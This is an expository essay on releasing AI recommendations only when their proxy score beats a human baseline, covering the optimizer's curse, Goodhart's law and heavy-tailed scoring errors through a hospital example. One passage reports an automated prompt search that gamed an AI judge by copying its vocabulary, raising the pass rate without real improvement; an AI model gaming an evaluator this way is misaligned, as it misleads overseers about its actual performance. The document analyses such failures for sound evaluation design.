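# Releasing AI recommendations when they beat a human baseline on the system's own score

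## What the release rule compares

A gate is a rule that decides whether a system releases or withholds an output. Organisations put gates in front of AI systems because having a person check every output uses up much of the time that automation was supposed to save. One simple design needs no such checking. The system generates several options, scores them, and releases the highest-scoring one only if it scores higher than what a person chose. Using the same score to pick an option and to compare it with the person's choice takes little extra work, but it makes a pass hard to interpret, because any error in the score that helped the option win also helps it pass the gate.

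### A hospital with twenty plans

Suppose a hospital has a model, trained on the records of past patients, that scores any treatment plan for any patient from 0 to 100. The score is the predicted chance that the patient will have recovered after 90 days. When a new patient arrives, the doctor writes a plan, a second program proposes 20 alternatives, and the model scores all 21. The system picks the highest-scoring alternative, a method called best-of-N (here, N is 20), and shows it to the doctor only if it outscores the doctor's plan. Otherwise it shows nothing, and the doctor's plan stands.

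The model's number is the proxy score, S, the measurable quantity that the system optimizes in place of what people want. The true value, V, is how well the patient would do under a plan, judged by what the doctor and patient care about. For convenience, V uses the same 0 to 100 scale, although pain, side effects and life at home do not fit it easily. Nobody knows V when the gate is applied, and afterwards the hospital learns at most how the patient did under the one plan the patient received. The human baseline is the doctor's plan or, where the comparison is numerical, that plan's score.

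Write e for the error of the score, so that e = S − V. Then

S(winner) − S(doctor) = [V(winner) − V(doctor)] + [e(winner) − e(doctor)].

The left side is the margin, which is the only information available to the gate. Suppose the doctor's plan scores 71 and the winning plan scores 78. The 7-point difference could be 7 points of better recovery, no improvement and 7 points of error, or a plan that is 5 points worse with a score that overstates its quality by 12 points more than the doctor's score does.

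Errors in the score do damage when they differ from plan to plan. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the simplest harmless case, in which the score equals the true value plus a constant and so still ranks everything correctly. In the hospital, a model that rates every plan for a patient 10 points too high does no damage, because the 10 points cancel in the subtraction.

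### Better, lucky or wrongly scored

A plan can pass because it is better than the doctor's. The doctor may have weighed three options while the program went through twenty, and one of the other seventeen was good. Nothing needs fixing in that case, and any safeguard the hospital adds will sometimes hold back a plan that would have helped.

A plan can also pass because its score is too high by chance. If only a handful of past patients had anything like plan 14, and they happened to do well, the model will rate plan 14 too highly. A model trained on a different year's patients would have favoured some other plan. Picking the top score out of twenty tends to select plans whose scores were inflated in this way, an effect known as the winner's curse or optimizer's curse. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, describe the same difficulty in randomized experiments, where the treatment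 with the best average may be better or may have benefited from noise in the sample, and we can't tell which from the average alone.

The gate can release many plans by chance alone. If all 21 plans are equally good and their scores differ only by independent noise of the same size, each is equally likely to score highest, so the doctor's plan does so one time in 21. The gate therefore releases one of the program's plans for about 95% of patients, even though none of those patients is better off.

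The remaining way to pass is proxy exploitation, in which a plan earns a high score through a systematic error in the scoring. Suppose the hospital's doctors have always sent patients home early when they were already doing well. Early discharge is then correlated with good recovery in the records, and the model gives a high score to any plan that includes it. Among twenty candidates, those with the earliest discharge will tend to score highest. Another year of records from the same doctors would only reinforce the mistake. This can happen even if the program that writes the plans has no representation of the error and no intention to use it, because keeping the highest-scoring plan is enough to exploit the error.

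Wahi reports an instance from a production system that identified defects and gave reasons. An automated search revised the system's instructions, and a judge (here, an automated evaluator) graded the reasons. One revision raised the judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system identified defects no more precisely than before. The revision would have looked like a very large improvement if precision had not been measured independently. That measurement makes the incident unusually easy to interpret, though a single incident is little evidence of how often this happens.

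Luck and exploitation produce the same margin but need different remedies. Fresh data helps against luck, because noise that raised plan 14's score in one set of records will not usually raise it in the next. Discounting the winning score also helps. Neither does much against the early-discharge error, which the same model will repeat on every new patient. To catch that error, the hospital needs a second measure that does not share the flaw, such as actual outcomes or the judgement of outside specialists. Wahi makes this distinction between independent inputs and independent evaluators, noting that new cases scored by the old evaluator can expose memorized answers but miss a shortcut in the scoring, while a new evaluator on the old cases can expose the shortcut but miss the memorization. In practice, a winning plan is likely to be somewhat better, somewhat lucky and somewhat overrated by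 the model, and how much each remedy helps depends on the proportions.

### Single outputs and whole systems

The hospital's gate applies to single outputs, each a plan for one patient. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, study a similar gate, in which one AI component writes an answer and another scores it. If the score clears a threshold, the workflow releases the answer. Otherwise the first component revises it, and if no version passes within a set number of rounds, the task goes to a human expert. Their case study uses questions about financial reports, where the scoring component might pass an answer that took its figures from the wrong year. Cho and Sun prove that lowering the threshold or allowing more rounds never reduces the share of tasks released, but can raise or lower the error rate among the released answers. Their threshold is fixed,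 while the hospital's is the doctor's own score, which varies from patient to patient.

Other gates compare whole systems and decide whether a challenger replaces the incumbent already in use. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy ran a loop of this kind, called autoresearch, on code he had already tuned by hand for training a small language model. An AI agent edited the code, trained the model for up to five minutes, and kept the edit if the metric improved. The edited code then became the incumbent. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, and that the same 20 changes sped up the training of a larger model by 11%. The result on the larger model is better evidence than the 20 passes on the small one, because the agent had not been searching on the larger model. However, that test applied all 20 changes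 together, so some of them may have contributed nothing.

The level at which the rule is applied changes how much chance affects the result. A system-level gate can average scores over hundreds of test cases, which reduces noise, whereas the hospital has one score for each plan and one patient to treat. But a false pass at system level affects every later case, and these gates tend to be run repeatedly on the same small test set. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested the usual rule of keeping a change if the score rises, using small language models that revise their own instructions. In runs where no real improvement was available, the rule still accepted between 13 and 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of those changes brought no gain on fresh problems. Well-known self-modifying agents such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own code, and Voyager, which builds a library of skills,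 also keep changes based on measured scores.

Berman and colleagues note that a well-optimized default leaves little room for improvement, so most challengers will have no real effect. Similarly, the better a hospital's doctors are, the larger the share of passes it should attribute to luck or to errors in the model.

### The case for the rule

The rule is still easy to apply. It requires only one score per candidate from a model the hospital already owns, with no new records, expert panel or retraining. In Karpathy's view, an agent swarm can work on any metric that is "reasonably efficient to evaluate", and a gate benefits from the same efficiency.

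When none of the twenty plans outscores the doctor's, the patient gets the doctor's plan, as they would have without the system. The rule can therefore do harm only in cases where it releases a plan. If the score ranks plans correctly, every released plan is better than the doctor's, even if the scores themselves are badly off.

A perfect order is more than the selection step requires. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work out what best-of-N depends on. Rank all the candidates that a generator might produce by their score, from u = 0 at the bottom to u = 1 at the top, and let Q(u) be the average true value of the candidates at rank u. The average true value of the winner is then

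∫₀¹ Q(u) · N·u^(N−1) du.

The factor N·u^(N−1) concentrates near the top rank as N grows. With N = 20, about 64% of winners come from the top 5% of scores. If the curve Q never turns downward, higher-scoring candidates are on average at least as good as lower-scoring ones. A larger N then never lowers the average true value of the winner, however common individual errors are.

This condition seems to hold fairly often. Gui and colleagues used 13 reward models, which are trained to predict how good an answer is, to score public pools of 32 answers per question across five tasks. In 59 of the 65 combinations of task and model, the answers in the top eighth of scores were at least as good as the average answer. The six exceptions were all in code generation.

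Those results support picking a plan by score, but the gate also compares that plan with the doctor's. In the experiments, the alternative to the winner is a random candidate from the same generator. The doctor's plan may be much better than a random candidate, and it may rest on something the doctor noticed that isn't in the records. Best-of-20 could therefore beat the average of the twenty and still lose to the doctor. The researchers could also measure Q directly because they had correct answers to check against, and even so Gui and colleagues warn against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the size of the pool. The gate does not test whether the score tracks true value among the plans it will actually compare, including the few with the highest scores and the doctor's own, but the case for the gate depends on this.

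### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the general name for the failure of that condition. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin later reformulated the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularized it. The familiar wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

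Goodhart's law groups together different failures, which *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts into four types. In the mildest, regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy score also selects for high noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model, such selection still improves results on the goal, but by less than the proxy scores suggest.

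Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches options unlike those on which the proxy was shown to work. If Plan 14 combines three drugs at doses that no past patient received, the model's score for it is an extrapolation.

In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are correlated for a reason that changing the proxy does not affect. The early-discharge plans are one example. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives another for written answers. Informative answers may tend to be both longer and better, so a learned score may come to reward length, and selecting on that score then picks longer answers that are no better.

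Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with its own aims. If the hospital paid a vendor for each released plan, the vendor would have an incentive to tune the plan-writing program to exploit the model's weaknesses.

These categories only partly match the distinction between luck and exploitation. Luck is one source of regressional Goodhart, but height would remain an imperfect guide to basketball ability however often the scouts measured it. Systematic errors come mostly from the extremal, causal and adversarial forms. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Which form occurs depends on how the largest errors are distributed. Even the weak form can be a problem for a gate, because each release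 replaces a decision that a competent person made.

### What a gate designer has to settle

For the hospital, all this comes down to a series of practical questions:

1. How far above its true value does the winning score lie on average, given twenty candidates and the noise in the model?
2. Do the very highest scores still go with good plans, or mostly with errors of the model?
3. Does the model treat the doctor's plan as fairly as it treats the program's?
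4. How much should the hospital take off the winning score before it relies on it?
5. Do the recorded outcomes of past patients bear out the gain?
6. For which patients should the system choose the plan, and for which the doctor?
7. How high should the hospital set the bar for release, and how many expert judgements does it need to justify that bar?
8. Will the gate still work after a year of use, with the same data behind it and a stream of new models and new plans in front of it?
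9. When a plan does pass, what can the hospital honestly tell the doctor about it?

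## How much choosing the best score inflates it

The winning score is too high on average even if the hospital's model is right on average about every plan. In *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect. They built on Harrison and March, who in 1984 wrote of "postdecision surprise", the difference between a choice's actual value and its estimated value. Anyone who always takes the option with the highest estimate should expect the actual value to be lower than the estimate on average.

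The curse can arise without a flaw like the early-discharge error. Suppose the hospital could retrain its model many times, each time on the records of different but similar patients. The score is unbiased if a plan with a true value of 70 gets scores that average 70 across those models.

### Why the maximum is biased

If two plans are both truly worth 70 and a model is equally likely to score each of them 65 or 75, each score is right on average. But if the errors are independent, at least one plan will score 75 in three cases out of four, so the higher score averages 72.5.

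High and low errors fail to cancel because they affect the maximum differently. When one plan's score rises above the other, the maximum rises with it, point for point. When it drops below the other, the other plan becomes the winner and the maximum stops falling. A function with this shape is convex, and Jensen's inequality holds for convex functions: the average of the function is at least as large as the function of the averages. For unbiased scores this gives

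E[max(S₁, …, S_N)] ≥ max(E[S₁], …, E[S_N]) = max(V₁, …, V_N).

Berman and colleagues derive the winner's curse this way for an experiment with two treatments. The right-hand side is the true value of the best plan. The winner can't be worth more than that, so its score exceeds its own true value by at least as much as it exceeds the best plan's.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a proof that needs only two comparisons. Let w be the plan with the highest score and b the plan that is truly best. Then

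S(w) − V(w) ≥ S(w) − V(b) ≥ S(b) − V(b).

Replacing V(w) with V(b) in S(w) − V(w) cannot raise the difference, because no plan is worth more than b. Then replacing S(w) with S(b) cannot raise it either, because no plan scores higher than w. The result, S(b) − V(b), averages zero, so S(w) − V(w) averages zero or more. The errors don't have to be independent, normal or equally large for this to hold. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) adds that the average is exactly zero only if the best option is certain to score highest.

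The proof gives the direction of the bias but not its size. In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options are all truly worth zero, and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate then averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is 85% of a standard deviation. With four options it is 1.03 standard deviations, and with ten it is 1.54. For N options it is

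m_N = ∫ x · N · Φ(x)^(N−1) · φ(x) dx,

where φ is the normal bell curve and Φ(x) is the share of it below x. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the general form of this integral, which also covers the second-highest value and so on down. The factor N·Φ(x)^(N−1) is the same weight on the top ranks that appeared in the formula for best-of-N. For twenty options, m_N is about 1.87.

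### The doctor's plan against the best of twenty

Suppose all 21 plans for a patient are equally good and the errors in their scores are independent, with a standard deviation of 4 points. The doctor wrote a plan without looking at any scores, so the error in its score averages zero. The error in the winner's score averages 1.87 × 4, or about 7.5 points. In the earlier example, the winning plan scored 78 and the doctor's scored 71. That 7-point lead is slightly smaller than the average lead we would expect if the system's plans were no better than the doctor's.

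Both the lead and the chance of release grow with the number of candidates:

| Plans proposed | Chance that the gate releases one | Average lead, in standard deviations | Average lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.85 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 91% | 1.54 | 6.2 |
| 20 | 95% | 1.87 | 7.5 |
| 100 | 99% | 2.51 | 10.0 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 3.24 | 13.0 |

With N plans, the chance of release is N/(N + 1), or 20 in 21 for twenty plans. The lead grows more slowly as N increases, and going from 20 plans to 1,000 less than doubles it. A common approximation for m_N, the square root of 2 ln N, is accurate only for very large N. For twenty plans it gives 2.45, which overstates the inflation by almost a third.

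These averages cover every patient, including the one in 21 for whom the doctor's plan scores highest. The doctor sees only the released plans, which lead by an average of about 1.98 standard deviations, or 7.9 points. When a plan is released, the winner's score is on average about 1.89 standard deviations too high and the doctor's about 0.09 too low, because the gate has screened out the patients for whom the doctor's plan had the luckiest score.

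*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) shows by calculation that this screening inflates margins even when the program proposes only one plan. Suppose that plan is 4 points worse than the doctor's, and the error in the margin has a standard deviation of 4 points. The plan passes only when the error exceeds 4 points, which happens about 16% of the time. In those cases the error averages 6.1 points, so the doctor sees an average lead of about 2 points for a plan that is 4 points worse.

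In the case of twenty equally good plans, the system's whole lead comes from choosing its plan by score when the doctor did not. If the system submitted one of its twenty plans at random, the average lead would be zero and the gate would release the system's plan half the time. If the doctor also selected on the score, by drafting three equally good plans and submitting the one the model scored highest, the doctor's score would be inflated by 0.85 standard deviations. The system's average lead would then drop to about 1.02 standard deviations, and the chance of release to 20 in 23, or 87%.

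Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, points out that an accurate estimate is a disadvantage when the highest estimate wins. Among ten bidders for an item worth the same to all of them, a bidder with a perfect estimate wins only if the other nine all estimate too low, which happens about once in 500 auctions. The same problem affects the doctor's plan when it is a standard treatment that thousands of past patients received, because the model may score it with hardly any error. If that score were perfect, the plan would be kept over twenty equally good alternatives only if the model scored all twenty too low. With independent errors, that happens for about one patient in a million, compared with one in 21 when the doctor's score is as noisy as the rest.

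### Errors that plans have in common

Scores from one model rarely have independent errors. Records that make a patient look fitter than the patient is raise all 21 scores together, and that part of the error cancels in the margin. In Smith and Winkler's version of the two-plan example, perfectly correlated errors remove the inflation altogether: the higher score is 75 half the time and 65 half the time, which averages to the correct 70. Owen and Steck (1962), in *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution*, showed how to get the average of the maximum in the correlated case from the independent one. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ and each has standard deviation σ, the average lead is

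σ · √(1 − ρ) · m_N.

With a correlation of 0.5, the lead in the hospital falls from 7.5 points to 5.3. The gate still releases a plan for 20 patients out of 21, because each of the 21 plans remains equally likely to score highest.

The chance of release falls if the program's plans share an error that the doctor's plan doesn't have, which could easily happen when all twenty are variations on one idea. With a correlation of 0.5 among the program's plans and none with the doctor's, the gate releases a plan for about 85% of patients. With a correlation of 0.9, it releases one for about 66%, and the average lead is 2.4 points. But the shared error no longer cancels in the margin, so all twenty of a patient's plans may be overrated at once, and close agreement among their scores doesn't protect against this.

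A hospital could also have several models score each plan and average the scores. This reduces the inflation to the extent that the models make different errors about the same plan, but errors they all share stay in the comparison. Arbuzov works out a case in which automated judges score 20 equally good AI systems, and each judge has consistent biases as well as random noise in each score. With one judge, the winner's score is inflated by 2.09 units. Averaging ten judges with uncorrelated biases reduces the inflation to 0.66. If the biases have a correlation of 0.9, ten judges reduce it only to 1.07, and adding more cannot bring it below 0.89.

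### When some plans really are better

Equally good plans are the worst case, because then the winner's entire lead is error. Real plans differ, and a high score is partly earned. Let λ be the share of the variation in the program's scores that comes from real differences between its plans. With independent errors, the winning score exceeds the winner's true value by

σ · √(1 − λ) · m_N

on average. As λ approaches 1, the inflation disappears.

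Suppose the true values of the twenty plans have a standard deviation of 4 points, the same as the errors, so that λ is one half. The winner then scores about 10.6 points above the program's average plan, and 5.3 of those points are real. If the doctor's plan is about as good as that average plan, the patient gains 5.3 points from the switch, half the gain the score predicts. But a good doctor's plan will be better than the program's average. If it is 5.3 points better, it is as good as the typical winner, but it still scores about 5.3 points lower, and the gate replaces it for about 86% of patients.

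Hu and Tang measured the inflation in a process similar to the gate. They had small Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model proposed four rewrites, scored them on a small set of questions and kept the best one if it outscored the current instruction. A separate set of 600 questions, never used for selection, gave a good estimate of the true values. Across nine settings with 16 scoring questions, the winner's real advantage over the average rewrite was between 1% and 51% of its measured advantage.

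They also compared the theory with the gains reported when loops accepted a rewrite in the first round. With 16 questions, these gains were too high by 9.1 points on average, and the theory predicted 9.0. With 64 questions, the average excess was 3.2 points and the prediction was 3.8. With 256, the excess was 0.1 and the prediction was 1.3. The predictions were good on average but not for individual tasks. In one setting with 16 questions, the theory predicted an excess of 7.0 points, but the actual excess was 12.9. A hospital could therefore use the theory to judge whether it should worry about 1 point or 10, but it would need more than the formula to correct precisely for its own patients.

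After 20 rounds on the same questions, the loops' final scores exceeded accuracy on the separate set by 13 to 20 points with 16 questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256. Reusing the questions adds to the inflation, so these figures don't measure the effect of choosing the best score once.

### Inflation and regret

An inflated score and a bad choice are different problems. Berman and colleagues separate three quantities:

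- the bias against the chosen option's true value, S(winner) − V(winner)
- the bias against the best option's true value, S(winner) − V(best)
- the regret, V(best) − V(winner), which is what is lost by not choosing the best option

The regret equals the winning score's bias relative to the chosen option's true value minus its bias relative to the best option's true value. If the winning plan scores 78 but is truly worth 70, and the best of the twenty plans is worth 74, the score is 8 points above the chosen plan's value and 4 points above the best plan's value, so the regret is 4 points.

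Regret depends only on which plan the system picks. Taking 8 points off all twenty scores would leave the same winner and the same regret of 4 points, but it would change the decision at the gate, because the winner would score 70 and fall below the doctor's 71. The scores can therefore rank the program's plans correctly and still be too high or too low to compare with the doctor's score.

Whether the patient gains from the release depends on V(winner) − V(doctor), which none of the three quantities measures. If the doctor's plan is truly worth 72, the release leaves the patient 2 points worse off, even though the margin was 7 points in the system's favour. Finding the best of the twenty plans, worth 74, would have helped here, but on other days even the best of the twenty is worse than the doctor's plan.

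An inflated score can easily belong to the best option. Smith and Winkler varied their example so that the three options are worth −Δ, 0 and Δ, with the same errors as before. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a *Correction to* that paper, give these results:

| Separation Δ | Chance of picking the best option | Expected disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
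| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

At a separation of 1, the highest estimate identifies the best option almost three-quarters of the time, but it is still about half a standard deviation too high. The best option tends to have the highest estimate when its error is favourable, so even a correct choice is usually overestimated.

The 2006 paper had reported a disappointment of only 0.22 at a separation of 1, an error the authors attribute to their simulation. The old figures match the bias against the best option, which is always smaller than the disappointment. The difference between 0.54 and 0.22 is then the average regret, 0.32. Even the people who named the curse could end up with the wrong quantity, so a hospital that reports "the bias" of its gate should say which one it means.

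The inflation may do little harm when the program is only choosing among its own plans. If the scores are equally reliable and nothing else distinguishes the plans, the one with the highest score is still the best bet. The statistician Andrew Gelman argues in a 2026 blog post, *The optimizer's curse*, that the naive estimate is too optimistic but the decisions need not be bad. The inflation matters more when someone uses the score to estimate the size of the gain. Hu and Tang ran GEPA, a program that searches for better instructions for a language model, with 16 questions to select on. On one task, the reported improvement was 38.8 points and the real one was 19.2. On another, the reported improvement was 18.8 points and the real one was 1.2. A gate requiring a 10-point gain would have passed both, even though the second fell short.

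### Why the curse seems to break a rule of probability

A reader of Gelman's post reported being confused "for a long while" because the curse seemed to violate the tower property of expectations. Under this property, also called the law of total expectation, if you split the cases into groups, the overall average equals the properly weighted average of the group averages. Since every plan's error averages zero and the winner is always one of the plans, it seems that the winner's error should average zero too.

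Splitting the cases by which plan wins gives

E[e(winner)] = Σᵢ P(i wins) · E[eᵢ | i wins].

Plan 14's error averages zero over all the models the hospital might have trained, including those in which plan 14 loses. Over only the models in which it wins, its error averages more than zero, because a favourable error makes it more likely to win. The terms on the right are therefore not zero, so the rule holds and gives a positive answer. The reader resolved this by noting that payoffs are estimated from samples, so the chosen option is itself random. If the winner had been picked using a separate set of scores with independent errors, winning would carry no information about these errors, and every term would be zero.

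Gelman's post concerns choosing the best-looking option in each of many groups, as the hospital does for each patient. Averaging over patients does not remove the bias. Over a thousand patients with twenty equally good alternatives each, the average lead among released plans would approach 7.9 points, and the hospital would become increasingly confident of a gain that does not exist.

An estimate avoids the optimizer's curse if it is right on average for given scores. An unbiased score is instead right on average for a given true value, which the hospital doesn't know when it chooses a plan. The scores determine which plan wins, so an estimate that is right on average for any given scores is also right on average for the winner. A commenter under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes Smith and Winkler's diagnosis that the key issue is "proper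 conditioning". *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* works through the algebra and notes that such an estimate has to start from an assumption about how good plans are before anyone scores them. The guarantee fails if that assumption is wrong.

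## When the highest scores are errors of the measure

The formulas for the winner's curse assumed normally distributed errors. Under that assumption, and if the model scores all plans equally reliably, a plan with a higher score is better on average, even though the score overstates how good it is. With other kinds of error, a very high score can be a sign that the scoring has gone wrong.

The important quantity for a gate is E[V | S > t], the average true value of the candidates whose scores exceed a threshold t. In the hospital, t is the score of the doctor's plan. Raising t can increase this average, leave it unchanged, or even lower it. If a gate releases too many bad plans, a higher threshold helps only if the average rises with t. If the average stays flat, the hospital releases fewer plans, and they are no better on average.

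### Large values and large errors

A plan can exceed the threshold because its true value is high, because its error is high, or through some of both. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, work out which of these dominates as the threshold rises. If errors are independent of true value, then

E[V | S > t] = ∫ v · f(v) · P(e > t − v) dv ÷ ∫ f(v) · P(e > t − v) dv,

where f(v) is how common candidates of value v are. Each value counts in proportion to the chance that the error supplies the missing t − v points.

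Suppose true values and errors are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the threshold is 20 points above the average plan's value. An average plan passes only if its error is more than 20 points, while a plan worth 8 points more passes if its error is more than 12, which is about 4,700 times as likely. Plans worth 8 points more are about one-seventh as common as average plans, but among the plans that pass, they outnumber average ones by more than 600 to 1.

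Now suppose that large errors follow a power law, so that the chance of an error above x points falls as 1/x³. An error of more than 12 points is then only 4.6 times as likely as one of more than 20, and average plans outnumber the better ones above the threshold. With a threshold 40 points above the average, the corresponding ratio is about 2. As the threshold rises further, the ratio approaches 1, and the plans that pass increasingly resemble a random sample of all plans.

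Kwa and colleagues prove general versions of both results. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. Suppose errors are independent of true value and have a slightly stronger form of this property, and the tail of true value is sufficiently lighter. Then E[V | S > t] approaches the plain average E[V] as t grows, so in the limit selecting for high scores is no better on average than choosing at random. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. If the errors instead have a tail light enough that P(e > t + 1)/P(e > t) goes to zero, and true value has no upper limit, E[V | S > t] grows without limit.

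The proof for heavy tails groups the candidates above the threshold by true value. Candidates with very low values are rare and need even larger errors to pass. Candidates good enough to pass with almost no error are much rarer than errors large enough to carry an ordinary candidate over the threshold. Candidates that combine a fairly high value with a fairly high error are also rare, because a very high total is more likely to come from a single extreme error. Most candidates that pass therefore have ordinary values. Across that range, the chance of a large enough error is almost constant, so passing gives almost no information about which of them are better.

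A score from 0 to 100 cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. Kwa and colleagues treat a bounded score as effectively heavy-tailed if it can get large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range.

Most of their paper is about training, where developers often penalize a model for departing from its original behaviour. They prove that with a heavy-tailed score, a model can reach any average score with an arbitrarily small departure from that behaviour, by producing extreme outputs very rarely. Gates that compare whole systems on average scores have the same weakness. If a challenger copies the incumbent on 999 cases out of 1,000 and receives a score 5,000 points too high on the last one, its average score is 5 points higher than the incumbent's.

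Keeping every score between 0 and 100 prevents this, because one case in 1,000 can then shift the average by at most 0.1 points. But it doesn't help with the choice among twenty plans. Gui and colleagues point out that best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, so it selects the same plan if an unlimited score is converted to a 0 to 100 range without changing the order.

### When true value has a ceiling

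No plan can give a patient more than a 100% chance of recovery, so the hospital can't expect the value of its winners to grow without limit. Gui and colleagues analyse best-of-N for true values with a lowest and a highest possible level. They start from the curve Q(u), the average true value of candidates at score rank u. Write W(N) for the average true value of the winner among N candidates. One more candidate changes it by

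W(N + 1) − W(N) = ∫₀¹ u^N · (1 − u) dQ(u).

An extra candidate matters only if it outscores the current winner. The factor u^N(1 − u) is the chance that the old winner ranks below u and the new one above it, and the gain or loss is the change in Q between their ranks. This factor peaks at u = N/(N + 1). The effect of going from 20 plans to 21 therefore depends mainly on how Q changes around the 95th percentile of scores, while the effect of going from 1,000 to 1,001 depends mainly on how it changes around the 99.9th.

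If Q rises to a single peak and then declines, W(N) either does the same or declines from the start. Either way, a designer can safely stop at the first N where adding another candidate no longer helps.

Whether Q falls near the top depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose that every plan is either good or bad, that 10% are good, and that good plans score one point higher on average. To reach any given score, a bad plan needs an error one point larger than a good plan does. If the errors are normally distributed, the larger error becomes less likely relative to the smaller one as the score rises, so almost all plans with extremely high scores are good.

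Kwa and colleagues' result for light tails doesn't cover Laplace errors, which have exponential tails. With these errors, the extra point always divides the likelihood by the same factor. If the scale of the errors is half a point, that factor is e², or about 7.4. Odds of 1 to 9 then become 7.4 to 9, so about 45% of the highest-scoring plans are good, however high their scores. With heavy-tailed errors, the extra point eventually makes almost no difference, and the share of good plans falls back to 10%.

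More candidates therefore keep helping with normal errors, stop helping with Laplace errors, and eventually hurt with heavy-tailed ones. Gui and colleagues checked this in simulations with up to 512 candidates. For Student-t errors with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, which have heavy tails, the winner's true value peaked and then fell at all six levels of correlation between score and value that they tried. A higher correlation shifted and shrank the decline but did not remove it. With 30 degrees of freedom, the errors are close to normal and no decline appeared, although the theory predicts one with many more candidates.

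### Errors that depend on the plan's value

All of this assumes that the size of a plan's error is unrelated to how good the plan is. Kwa and colleagues say this seems to fail in practice, and they give a counterexample to show why it matters. True values are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Plans worth between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all others have no error. The score is right on average at every true value, and none of the errors is heavy-tailed.

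In this example, candidates that score above 1 have an average true value of 0.74. Raising the threshold to 3 lowers the average to 0.34, because few candidates have a true value above 3 and many middling ones score that high through error. Above a threshold of 5, the middling candidates outnumber the excellent ones by more than 18,000 to 1.

Kwa and colleagues say that the average value of candidates above the threshold approaches 0 as the threshold rises, but it should approach 1. Errors among the middling candidates are normally distributed, so the most extreme scores go to the best of that group, which are worth 1. The counterexample still holds, because the average would have grown without limit if the errors had been independent.

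The outcome is worse when the worst candidates have the noisiest scores. This could easily happen in the hospital, because sensible plans tend to resemble treatments that many past patients received, while a bad plan may be unlike anything in the records. Suppose half of the program's plans are worth 70 and have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2, and the other half are worth 50 and have errors with a standard deviation of 8. Good plans outnumber bad ones by about 17 to 1 among those scoring above 74, but bad plans outnumber good ones by about 300 to 1 among those scoring above 80.

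Only about one plan in 23,000 scores above 80, so a program that writes twenty plans for each patient would rarely produce one. A program that searches 100,000 plans would almost always choose a bad one, and the hospital would do better picking a plan at random.

Gui and colleagues prove that with normal errors of this kind, the true value of the winner approaches the value at which the noise is largest. At extreme scores, a difference in the spread of the errors outweighs any fixed difference in value. In their simulations with the most noise at low values, the winner's value declined within 512 candidates in four of six cases. In the largest decline, it fell below the value of a random candidate. In one of the failing cases, the score still ranked about 83% of pairs of candidates correctly, which most people would take as a sign that it was working.

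### Auditing the top ranks

Accuracy over all pairs is a poor guide here because best-of-N rarely picks from most of the range. With 64 candidates, half of the winners come from roughly the top 1% of scores. Gui and colleagues propose an audit of the ranks from which the winners actually come:

1. Collect cases in which each candidate has both a score and a reliable judgement of its true value. Split the cases into two halves.
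2. In the first half, rank the candidates within each case by score, averaging any ties. Then average the true value at each rank over the cases, which gives an estimate of Q.
3. Subtract the average true value of all candidates from the average true value of the top ranks. The difference is the tail excess. With 32 candidates per case, Gui and colleagues used the top four.
4. If the tail excess is negative, find the number of candidates at which best-of-N did best in the first half, and make that number the cap. If it is positive, leave N as it is.
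5. Test the cap on the second half by comparing best-of-N under the cap with best-of-N on the full pool. Then swap the halves and repeat.

The split prevents the same lucky cases from both suggesting the cap and confirming it. In symbols, the tail excess above rank τ is

T(τ) = 1/(1 − τ) · ∫ from τ to 1 of (Q(u) − E[V]) du.

The first step is difficult for the hospital because nobody learns how a patient would have done under the plans the patient did not receive. A panel of specialists could grade the plans instead. To find the sign of the tail excess, grading the top two or three plans and a few chosen at random from the twenty would be enough to estimate both averages. The specialists could also grade the doctor's plan, without knowing who wrote it, because a positive tail excess means only that the top plans beat the program's average, not that they beat the doctor's plan.

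An audit that finds no defect at one value of N provides little evidence about larger values. If a defect affects only the top 0.1% of scores, it can change the average value of a best-of-20 winner by at most 2% of the range of possible values. For the best of 1,000, the limit is 63%. Gui and colleagues prove that no finite pool can rule out such a defect at values of N larger than the pool, however smoothly the curve rises up to that point. A hospital that audits with 20 plans per patient and later switches to 200 has to audit again.

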